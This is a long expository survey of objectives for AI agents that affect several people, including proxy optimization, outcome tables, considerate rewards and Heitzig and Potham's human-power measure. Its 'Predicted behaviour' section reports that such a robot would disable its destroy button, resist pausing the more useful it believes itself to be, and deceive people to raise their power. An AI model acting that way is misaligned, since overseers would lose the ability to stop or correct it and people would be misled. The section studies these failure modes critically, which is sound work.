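Dump is a kind of insurance for the neighbours. Each accepts an average loss that is 0.5 larger in return for avoiding the risk of losing 10, and a cautious criterion values that exchange highly. The stranger bears the rest of the cost, and raising their loss from 20 to 2,000 would change nothing in the scores for the listed parties. In the example of Fast and Slow, caution about the operator's return favoured the policy that harmed the bystander. Here the agent takes account of three other people and caution has the same effect on the fourth. (Driving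 tests described later look for such shifts of risk in traffic.)

Caution can also protect people who aren't listed. If the unlisted person lived next door and faced the same 10% risk as the neighbours, a policy that reduced the neighbours' risk might well protect that person too. Caution hurts outsiders when the easiest way to protect the listed parties is to move the danger elsewhere.

### What an agent does to attributes it ignores

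Spread and Dump are fixed options, but a capable agent can keep searching for new ones. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when an agent's objective leaves something out. Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, each with a lowest possible value. Raising any attribute increases true utility but uses more resources. Because resources are limited, at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent maximizes a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the attributes can be different people's well-being. The ignored attributes are then the outcomes of people the proxy leaves out.

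Their first theorem is that if the agent's search settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the agent could lower an ignored attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that counts, and score higher. The theorem assumes that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. The minimum doesn't meet this condition, because helping someone who isn't worst off leaves it unchanged. The argument still works if the agent shares the freed resources among all the listed parties.

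One of Neth's examples becomes a problem about Ann and Bob if we let *a* and *b* be their outcomes. The resource limit is 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20, neither outcome can fall below 0, and true utility is *a* + *b*. The best total is about 6.64, or 3.32 each. If both start at 3 and only Ann is on the list, the agent raises her outcome to 4.25 and lowers Bob's to 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If Bob's outcome can fall to −100, the agent lowers it by another 100 to raise Ann's by 0.07, to about 4.32, and the total falls to about −95.7.

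The main theorem gives the conditions for losses of this kind. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded), ignoring the attributes' lowest possible values. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or bring true utility below u. If this condition holds, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy ignores, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, provided that attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. If the agent's progress is uneven, utility may recover at times, but it keeps returning to that level. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

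Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler set of assumptions that implies compactness. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources must never rise and must shrink towards zero. The resources needed for each unit of increase in an attribute must never fall below some fixed positive amount. The second assumption is a form of diminishing returns, which is plausible for many things people value.

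Neth notes that the theorem guarantees a loss only if some ignored attribute can fall far enough. For example, if Ann and Bob start at 2 each and neither can fall below 0, the agent raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a floor, although an incomplete proxy can do harm even when utility has one.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy ignores is above its lowest value today, and that every feasible state in which it is at that value is worse than today. If the condition holds, an agent that settles on a maximum of the proxy makes the world worse than it is today. The condition holds if Ann and Bob start at 3 each, because their total is 6 and pushing Bob to 0 allows a total of at most 4.25. It fails if they start at 2 each, because their total is then only 4. I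 think this condition is more useful to a designer, who can ask whether any gain to the listed parties would justify pushing an unlisted person as low as they can go.

The original model has no chance events, but Neth shows that each attribute can also be a party's expected outcome, or a cautious version that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The results still hold, so applying a risk measure to each listed party doesn't protect the unlisted ones. This extension doesn't cover criteria that depend on how the parties' outcomes are correlated, such as CVaR of the total.

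All these results assume that the agent can turn Bob's losses into gains for Ann. That is reasonable when Ann and Bob compete for money, road space or meeting rooms, but not when they share a danger such as an icy road, where slowing down protects them both.

Listing every attribute doesn't remove the danger, because a proxy can still trade them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such proxies over bounded sets of feasible states. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. For any efficient state, however low its true value, there is a proxy that includes every attribute but, when maximized, leads to a result no better than that state.

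In the example of Ann and Bob, a total that gives Ann at least 19 times Bob's weight leaves him with 0, as if he weren't on the list. Smaller errors do much less harm. If Ann has twice Bob's weight, she ends up with about 3.74 and he ends up with about 2.74, and the total is only 0.17 below the best. Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. In this example, at least, a person with roughly the right weight is far safer than one left off the list.

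Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The agent could hold every ignored attribute constant, in which case any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Or people could keep updating the proxy as the world changes. Neth replies that both may require measuring the things the designer left out because they were hard to measure. A more modest plan is to stop the agent when things seem to be getting worse, though delayed harms and outside events can make it hard to tell when that is happening.

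### Does the table only move the problem?

With an outcome table, a designer may forget to include people, where previously they might have forgotten penalties. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the table achieves much. They prove a lower bound on how much information a fixed objective must contain to keep a very capable agent safe. The bound grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that identifying a single outcome would take terabytes of information, and that perhaps millions or billions of alternatives would be needed.

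The proof by Marklund and colleagues assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or nothing about those outside a known group of equally good outcomes. An outcome table assumes the opposite. Once Bob has a row, anything that lowers his outcome counts against a policy, including events nobody thought to describe. If that assumption is roughly right, a short description covers a great many outcomes. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping similar outcomes would help enough, but they leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

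In practice, an outcome scale can catch harm that happens in ways nobody listed. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules but splashes them by driving fast through puddles. A designer who records how pedestrians fare doesn't have to think of puddles, as long as the scale includes getting soaked, whereas writing a penalty for each kind of harm would require it. If each of 10 parties could be harmed in 20 ways, the designer would need 200 penalties but only 10 rows of outcomes, one for each party.

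This benefit disappears if the designer measures causes instead of outcomes. Shi and Knox allow a reward to leave out a variable if it covers all of that variable's direct causes, which can save money when outcomes are expensive to measure. Suppose the designer's diagram shows a pedestrian's injury as depending only on the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. According to the diagram, a reward that includes both would cover injuries, but it would miss an injury to someone who slips on water the car has splashed, which recording injuries directly would catch.

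A list of parties is also easier to audit than a list of possible harms. Someone can stand on the street and write down who is there. An auditor can also use a log of the agent's actions to trace whom each one reached and check whether those people are on the list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a record linking decisions to actions as a precondition for any liability rule, since nobody can apportion harm without one. It also notes how one error can spread, as when an agent misreads a page and places forty orders before anyone looks. An audit therefore has to follow an action's later effects as well as its immediate ones.

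When the auditor finds a missing person, the designer can add a row and recompute the scores. For Spread and Dump, that one row reverses the choice. An auditor could also search for victims before release by adding simulated bystanders and measuring what happens to them, as Yang and colleagues did.

Audits can also miss people. A street survey won't find those who are born later or who live downwind. A broad row can also hide harm to an individual. If 100 pedestrians share a row that records their average outcome, a loss of 20 for one of them appears as a loss of only 0.2. An extra row may force the agent to choose a policy that is worse for its operator, so the operator has a reason not to search thoroughly, which is a good argument for an independent auditor.

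I think the table does move the problem, but to a place where people are more likely to find it. This is a real improvement when the parties are nearby and their losses are measurable, but a much smaller one when the agent's model or the outcome scale is wrong.

### Harms missing from a complete list

The entries in an outcome table are predictions, so they can be no better than the model behind them. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that treated a sleeping woman's hair as dust and got caught in it. The problem emerged only after companies sold such machines in Asia, where more people sleep on the floor. The woman would probably have been on any list of parties, and any sensible scale would include her pain. But a model based on homes where everyone sleeps in a bed might give the accident a probability of zero. No risk measure would then help, not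 even the worst case, which covers only the states in the model.

An outcome scale is still of some use after such an accident. The woman's report gives her row a much lower number than the model predicted, which shows the designer that the model is wrong. A list of penalties might have no place for the report. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognizing it as bad. A robot may detect a scratch on the wall without having any information that scratches are unwelcome, and a scale for the homeowner's outcome can supply that information. However, feedback takes a lot of effort to collect, may be late or biased, and does not help the first victim. Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public repository where researchers can report new cases, which could at least let other designers learn from the first case.

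Listing a person doesn't protect them from a harm that the scale doesn't measure. Saisubramanian and colleagues also describe automated cars that swerved left and right to work out their position in the lane, which could frighten the driver. If the driver's row records only injuries, a policy that swerves and one that doesn't can have identical outcome distributions, and by the argument above no criterion can distinguish between them.

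Loss of control can be just as hard to record. Yang and colleagues point out that a bystander may still be able to reach all the same places, but only through the assistant's actions and no longer through their own. A scale that records only where the bystander ends up would show no loss. Checking the list of parties wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the bystander may already be on it. Someone would have to find out what the bystander cares about, which is difficult when the bystander is a stranger.

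## Objectives for parties whose goals are unknown

A delivery robot can't ask every passer-by what matters to them, but its designer still has to fill in their rows of the outcome table. Researchers have used a range of interests that a stranger might have, the agent's own interests, and a measure of how many goals each person could reach.

### Guessing at other parties' prospects

*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, is an early design of this kind. It uses value functions, which give the return that a party can expect from each state of the world. The agent receives a set of possible value functions and a probability for each. It completes its task first, and the other parties then act in whatever state it leaves behind. On the step that ends the task, its reward is

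α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′),

where s′ is the final state, γ is the discount factor and F measures how good the final state is for the others. On earlier steps it gets only α₁ × own reward. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent counts itself and everyone else. There are four versions of F, in which P(V) is the probability of value function V and s₀ is the state at the start.

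| Added reward | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | the sum of P(V) × V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among value functions with P(V) above zero |
| Losses only | the sum of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |
| Worst-off party | the lowest αᵢ × E[Vᵢ(s′)] among the parties, with a coefficient αᵢ for each in place of α₂ |

One of their simulations shows how the first three rewards differ. Several agents enter a room from different points, and each wants to play with the same doll. With the expected-value reward, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it left the doll where the longest walk would be as short as possible. With the losses-only reward, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have hurt one of the others.

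A probability of 10% may mean that the value function belongs to one of ten people, or that there is a one in ten chance that a particular person has those interests. The worst-case reward treats the two the same way, while the worst-off-party reward averages over each person's possible interests before comparing people. Suppose Ann's prospects are worth 10 or 0, with equal probability, depending on what she wants, and Bob's are worth 3 for certain. The worst-case reward is 0. The worst-off-party reward is 3, because Ann's average is 5 and Bob is therefore worse off.

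Of the four criteria, the worst-off-party reward is the ex ante one, because it averages each party's possible prospects before comparing the parties. (The order makes no difference to the expected-value reward, which is a plain average.) But the agent calculates the reward in the state where its task ends, and training then averages over the possible final states, so the reward is ex post about luck during the task and ex ante only about luck after it. If the toss in Coin comes after the task, Ann and Bob both expect 2, so Coin scores 2. If the toss comes during the task, in each final state one of them has 0, so Coin scores 0.

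Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using the worst-case reward to avoid rare disasters. It protects against wrong guesses about what people value or can do, but gives little protection against unlikely accidents, because each value function averages over chance events. A 1% chance that someone loses 1,000 counts as a loss of 10. To guard against that accident, the designer would have to give it its own value function or apply a risk measure when calculating the value functions.

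### Why the agent might never finish

An agent can avoid a negative added reward by never finishing. Suppose it loses 1 on every step, the discount factor is 0.9, both coefficients are 1, and the others' prospects are worth −33 whenever it finishes. Finishing after T steps gives a return of −10 − 23 × 0.9ᵀ. Never finishing gives −10, which is higher than the return from finishing at any T.

The conditions in the previous section remove this incentive. Without discounting, an endless series of negative rewards adds up to minus infinity, so any policy that is certain to finish does better. The proof also requires α₁ > 0, because a completely selfless agent (α₁ = 0) loses nothing by waiting and could still avoid the penalty by never finishing.

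### One key for two agents

The main numerical test uses a simulated workshop where two agents must each build a box, and both need the only key. Because they work at the same time, the first agent receives a share of the second's reward at every step instead of at the end. The second agent follows a fixed rule and loses 100 if it never gets the key.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
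|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both thresholds follow from the returns. Putting the key back lowers the first agent's return by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Going second lowers the first agent's return by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1. In this example, a little care for the second agent, with α₂ just above 1/90, achieves the whole gain in total return, and raising α₂ above 1 only changes which agent waits.

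Too much care for one party can hurt another. In a second simulation, the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden, and its owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walked around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also lost 50 by building a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path. The agent built the fence even though it gave the third agent the same weight as itself, because each walk through the garden now counted as a loss of 200.

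The other parties' goals were not really unknown in these tests. In most tests, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the other agents first and took their value functions from that training. They leave open how to get a realistic set of value functions for real people, although they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing.

The work appeared at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2022. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) presented the idea as a route to pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI that suits people with differing values.

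### Using the agent as a stand-in

Two earlier methods use the agent's own abilities or rewards instead of modelling other people's interests. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards an agent for remaining able to do an unknown later task. That task is to reach a state drawn at random from all the states the agent might have to reach, and its value is γᴺ if reaching the state takes N steps. An agent that breaks a vase loses the value of every later task that involves the vase.

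This reward can also make an agent interfere with people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have ruled out later tasks involving the dish. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by counting only the later tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. Interference fell from once per run to zero with exact calculations, and from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run when a neural network estimated the values. The network version was less reliable at preventing damage. In the hardest test, it still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the added reward.

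Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that, without discounting, the basic version of this method is a special case of their expected-value reward in which all the value functions belong to the agent. The designer doesn't need a list of people, but other people's abilities count only where they coincide with the agent's. In the workshop, a robot that left with the only key could still do every later task that required it, but everyone else would be locked out.

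In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent imagines swapping places with another party and estimates how good that position would be by the agent's own standards. The agent then maximizes a weighted average of its own value and this estimate. In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other. An injured cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot, so selfish robots survived more easily by injuring the cat. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

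In another test, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to each of them, and each further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. If one party took all nine, the total value would be 5.4, while a split of five and four would be worth 7.4. The division was most equal when the robot gave itself and the person equal weight. A completely selfish robot hoarded the batteries, and one that gave itself only a quarter of the weight took fewer than the person.

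The swap works for harms that nearly everyone dislikes, such as being hit, but it fails when interests differ. For example, plugging into a wall socket may benefit a robot but not a cat. The method considered only one other party, and the programmers supplied the rule for swapping places. Bussmann and colleagues note that an agent with several neighbours could use the average or the minimum of their estimated values, so a designer using the method still has to choose a welfare function.

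### From prospects to abilities

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for how many of the other parties could still use a skill. In a simulated building, five others needed a key to collect their mail, but some couldn't enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which 40% of them could enter. With α₂ = 5, it chose a room that 80% could enter, and with α₂ = 25, it walked to the common area, which all of them could enter. The agent needed to know what the others could do but not how much they valued doing it.

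*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) extended this idea by training an agent to increase another agent's choice, estimated from the variety of states that other agent could reach. The method needs no information about the other agent's goals, but more choice sometimes leads to worse results. It also serves only one party. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, helping a user often disempowered a bystander, so an objective of this kind needs a rule for combining its effects on different people.

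Heitzig and Potham present the most developed proposal with such a rule in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revise the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They replace each person's welfare with power, the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals.

### How Heitzig and Potham measure power

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The robot uses a model of how the person would act if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make, and never guesses which goal they actually have.

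The calculation starts with capability. A person's capability C for a goal is 1 if they have already reached it. Otherwise it is γₕ times their average capability in the next state, where γₕ is a discount factor below 1. Capability is therefore the chance of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. A person's power is

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + … + Cₘ^ζ),

where C₁ to Cₘ are the capabilities for m possible goals and ζ is above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. If Ann can choose any one of four goals and be sure of reaching it at once, her power is log₂4, or 2 bits. If there are only two goals and she has a 50% chance of each whatever she does, her power is log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1 bit.

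The next formula combines the n people in one state:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)).

A higher ξ means more aversion to inequality. Finally, the robot combines all later times and all the ways events might turn out:

L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ],

where P₀, P₁ and so on are the values of P from now onwards and γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. A higher η means more aversion to uneven power over time, and a higher ρ means more aversion to uncertainty.

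The robot favours actions that lead to a high L but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and fully maximizing it might push those to undesirable levels.

### What the requirements force

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from requirements like those in Harsanyi's and Fleurbaey's theorems. For one person's power, they require that all goals count equally and that a goal for which the person has the same capability in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. With continuity and a rule that unreachable goals change nothing, these requirements imply that power must be measured by the sum f(C₁) + … + f(Cₘ) or an increasing function of it.

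Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so f must curve upwards. Multiplying every capability by the same discount must also never change a ranking. If capabilities can be zero, only functions of the form C^ζ meet this second condition, and they curve upwards only when ζ is above 1.

The logarithm follows from requiring that power add across independent choices. If Ann can choose between two meals and, separately, among four films, she has eight combined goals, and log₂8 = log₂2 + log₂4.

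When delay discounts everyone's capabilities equally, it subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power. If this must never change a ranking, each person's term must be linear or exponential in their power. Heitzig and Potham also require that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their positions, improves the total. This leaves only −2^(−ξI), with ξ above zero.

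The requirements allow several ways of discounting capability, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest. For aggregating over time and over possible outcomes, the requirements allow a plain total or average, a formula that favours unevenness, or one that penalizes it. Heitzig and Potham penalized unevenness in both cases so that the robot would keep power steady and reduce uncertainty. They derived the inequality aversion from an explicit requirement, but the risk aversion is the designer's direct choice.

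### Ann and Bob's power

We can test the objective on the four prospects by treating the outcomes as bits of power. The scores below include only power after the coin toss and use ξ = ρ = 1.

| Prospect | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Coin | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Shared | 0.18 | −0.09 | −1.01 |
| Safe | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Fixed and Coin always tie because the formula combines people within each state before accounting for chance. Chance within a person's capability works differently, since capability is already an average over what may happen. Shared beats Coin when η is 0.5 and loses to it when η is 2. Heitzig and Potham introduced η to discourage trading present power against future power, but with ρ = 1 it also determines whether it is worse for everyone to lose power together. The 2025 paper requires η to be above 1, which builds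 in catastrophe aversion, while the 2026 paper requires only a positive η.

An appendix to the 2026 paper describes the ex ante alternative, which evaluates each person's power over time and chance before combining the results across people. Heitzig and Potham give mostly practical reasons for their own order, such as being able to track humanity's total power at each moment.

The parameter ξ controls how strongly the objective protects someone's last choice. Suppose Ann, Bob and a third person, Cleo, have 1 bit of power each, and the robot could reduce Ann's power to 0. With ξ = 1, no gain for Bob alone could justify this, but gains for both Bob and Cleo would justify it if each ended up with more than 2 bits, which is the power to choose among more than four goals. In general, no gain to k others who start with 1 bit can justify it if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting Ann when a million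 others could gain would require a ξ of about 20.

Inequality aversion doesn't guarantee equal shares of resources either. In an example from the 2025 paper, a robot divides one unit of a resource between two people, and a share of m gives a person m² bits of power. With ξ = 1, the robot minimizes the sum 2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂), which is about 1.68 for an equal split and 1.5 if one person gets everything. The robot therefore gives everything to one person. With ξ = 4, an equal split would be better than giving everything to one person.

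### When should the robot ask again?

Suppose Ann wants the robot to do either A or B, but she presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Before she starts, the robot commits to act only after she has given the same answer k times. If her answers conflict, she starts a new round. Each press takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99 per step.

A round ends with the right action with probability 0.9ᵏ and with the wrong one with probability 0.1ᵏ. Otherwise there is another round. Let p be the chance of the right action and q the chance of another round. Ann's capability for her goal is then

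C = 0.99ᵏp / (1 − 0.99ᵏq).

For k = 2, p is 0.81 and q is 0.18, which gives a capability of about 0.964. She has the same capability for A as for B, so her power is log₂(2 × 0.964²), or 0.89 bits.

| Answers required | Chance that the robot finally does what Ann wants | Capability | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 | 0.88 |
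| 4 | 99.98% | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The robot will most likely require two answers, so it asks for confirmation once. A third answer would prevent a few more errors, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. The 2025 paper didn't discount the first round, and there the robot required three answers. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximized an older measure of empowerment would have no reason to ask, because it wouldn't take human mistakes into account.

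The example assumes that the robot's objective counts only Ann's present power. Once the robot has acted, only one result is possible, so her power is zero even if she got exactly what she wanted. Because delay preserves Ann's choice, Heitzig and Potham expect a robot whose objective also counts later power to ask her more often, which she might find annoying.

### Predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would make binding commitments, because people plan better when they know how it will react. It would tend to follow social norms that help people coordinate. It would also hesitate to give people dangerous things. In one calculation, a person has access to 100 goals and could receive a pill that causes a permanent coma. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step.

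The robot would usually let people pause it but not destroy it. In the 2026 paper's numerical example, its help raises a person's power from 90 to 100. It keeps the pause button working if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps, and it disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it. The more useful the robot believes it is, the less willing it is to be paused. This is a serious weakness, because people most need to stop a robot that is wrong about how useful it is.

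The robot might also lie. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people can each cooperate or defect, and each does best by doing the opposite of the other. If both predict each other correctly, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one in three chance. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a three in four chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the robot's reward is −10 when they know the truth and about −3.6 when it deceives them. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, but they say it isn't clear that such manipulation is undesirable when it raises total human power.

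The two papers include only one experiment, and it is small. A person in a simulated grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know this goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is good evidence that an agent can help without knowing the goal. But the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment couldn't show how the robot treats inequality or conflict between people.

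Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. They worry about "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate world model that makes people look more capable than they are. They also expect that the robot will sometimes gain more power than the people it helps, for instance when it makes discoveries only it can understand.

### What the designer still supplies

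The robot needs a list of people, a set of possible goals, a model of the world and a model of how people behave, but it doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals. A person missing from the list has no term in P, so the argument about unlisted parties in the previous section applies unchanged.

Adding a person to the list also lowers P, unless that person's power is infinite. With ξ = 1, P is 1 if Ann is the only person and has 1 bit of power, but it falls to 0 if Bob joins her, also with 1 bit. This does no harm while the list is fixed, but a robot that could influence how many people exist would have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and the question of who counts as human will cause problems in very large settings.

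The set of goals is harder to get right, because every goal counts equally. Suppose Ann can reach either a hospital or a café, which gives her 1 bit of power. If the robot blocks the road to the hospital and opens the way to a second café, she still has 1 bit. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. If each of the café's ten tables is a separate goal, Ann has eleven goals, including the hospital. Replacing the hospital with two more tables gives her twelve, so her power rises. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest treating every state in the world model as a goal. The designer then doesn't need a separate list of goals, but the score depends on how finely the model divides the world.

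### When more power doesn't make people better off

A person in constant pain may be able to reach almost every goal a healthy person can. If freedom from pain is one goal among a thousand, losing it lowers the person's score by about 0.0014 bits. The loss would count for far more in a welfare measure.

More options can also make people worse off if they sometimes choose by mistake. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot will offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably a person picks what they want. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and Ann would pick the one she wants only 53% of the time. With five options, she would pick it 83% of the time if it were among them. Offering 19 makes sense if she might want any of them. If she always wants one of the same five, the other 14 increase her power but make her worse off.

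*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, uses a definition that avoids some of these problems. The definition is based on whether people can perceive the world accurately and respond to it in line with their own values. By that standard, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, but the robot's lie to the two cooperators would be, even though it improves their chances of reaching their goals. However, a robot would need to know much more about people to apply this definition than to count the states they can reach.

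Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot learns what people probably want and gives those goals more weight. The hospital could then count for more than a table in a café. The robot would again depend on guesses about strangers' goals, but a wrong guess might do less harm if every other goal kept some weight.

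## Training an agent to maximize a welfare function

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize one expected return, and welfare functions that favour equality don't fit that form. Researchers therefore use multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which each step produces a list of rewards.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives each person one entry in the list. Its opening example is a delivery company whose agent maximizes the number of completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for those places, the agent neglects others. With a separate reward for each customer, the agent can maximize a welfare function of all the customers' returns.

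### Welfare functions on one list of returns

Suppose three parties end a run with returns of 1, 4 and 16.

| Welfare function | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1 + 4 + 16) / 3 | 7 |
| Power mean, p = ½ | ((√1 + √4 + √16) / 3)² | 5.44 |
| Generalized Gini, weights ½, ⅓ and ⅙ | ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × 16 | 4.5 |
| Nash welfare | (1 × 4 × 16)^(1/3) | 4 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 3 / (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/16) | 2.29 |
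| Soft maximin, k = 1 | −ln((e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹⁶) / 3) | 2.05 |
| Maximin | the lowest return | 1 |

Each function equals x when everybody has x, so each score is also the equally distributed equivalent of the list. A designer who uses Nash welfare would gladly swap these returns for 5 each, while one who uses the average would refuse.

The power mean of n returns is ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p). It equals the average at p = 1, approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note that only power means satisfy several standard axioms together, including equal treatment of the parties and independence of the common scale.

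The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest, as with the rank weights that Fleurbaey's results supported. Another way to compute it is to try every assignment of the weights to the parties and keep the lowest weighted total. For returns of 3 and 1 and weights of 2 and 1, the two totals are 7 and 5, so the score is 5.

Under maximin, an agent gets no credit for helping anyone but the worst-off party. Under soft maximin, it gets a little credit for helping the others, which suits training methods that improve a policy in small steps. One common form is −(1/k) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−kx). Raising k to 5 lowers the score in the table to 1.22, closer to the true minimum. Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power is of the same type.

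The units of each party's returns don't affect how Nash welfare ranks options, so the designer doesn't have to choose exchange rates between parties. Multiplying one party's returns by 10 raises the score of every option by the same factor. The ranking does depend on where zero is, so each party's returns need a meaningful zero. Nash welfare also has no sensible value for negative returns. A bystander's loss of 200 would need a constant added to it first, and the size of the constant can change the ranking. For example, returns of 1 and 9 score 3, which is worse than the score of 4 for returns of 4 each. If we add 10 to every return, the first pair scores about 14.5 and the second scores 14.

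### Welfare of expected returns or expected welfare of returns

The choice between ex ante and ex post criteria also arises in training, where researchers call them "scalarized expected returns" and "expected scalarized returns", respectively. Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies for two people. One gives returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, while the other always gives each person slightly less than 0.5.

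Under the first policy, each person's expected return is 0.5, so the Nash welfare of the expected returns is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. But in every run someone gets nothing, so the Nash welfare of each run is 0, and the expected Nash welfare is also 0. An agent that maximizes the welfare of expected returns picks the first policy, and one that maximizes expected welfare picks the second. If the second policy gives each person 0.45, the two policies are Coin and Safe with the payoffs divided by four.

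Expected welfare can't exceed the welfare of expected returns if the welfare function W is concave, as every function in the table is. Let m be the list of expected returns. A concave function never rises above a flat surface that touches it at m, so for some slopes g₁ to gₙ and every list of returns x,

W(x) ≤ W(m) + g₁(x₁ − m₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ − mₙ).

When we average both sides over runs, each difference xᵢ − mᵢ averages to zero, which leaves

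E[W(x)] ≤ W(E[x]).

In the example, the flat surface is the average of the two returns. It equals 0.5 in every run, while Nash welfare equals 0.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends maximizing expected welfare when the result of each run matters, and the welfare of expected returns when the average over many runs matters. With several parties, relying on the average also requires the same people to be present in every run. If the delivery car meets a different bystander each day, a good run today doesn't help the bystander who was harmed yesterday.

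### Why the agent must remember who has received what

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which values a state by the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of E[r + γV(s′)].

This recursion can ignore the past because earlier rewards add the same amount to every option. With a nonlinear welfare function, earlier rewards add different amounts to different options, because the welfare of past and future rewards together isn't the sum of their separate welfares.

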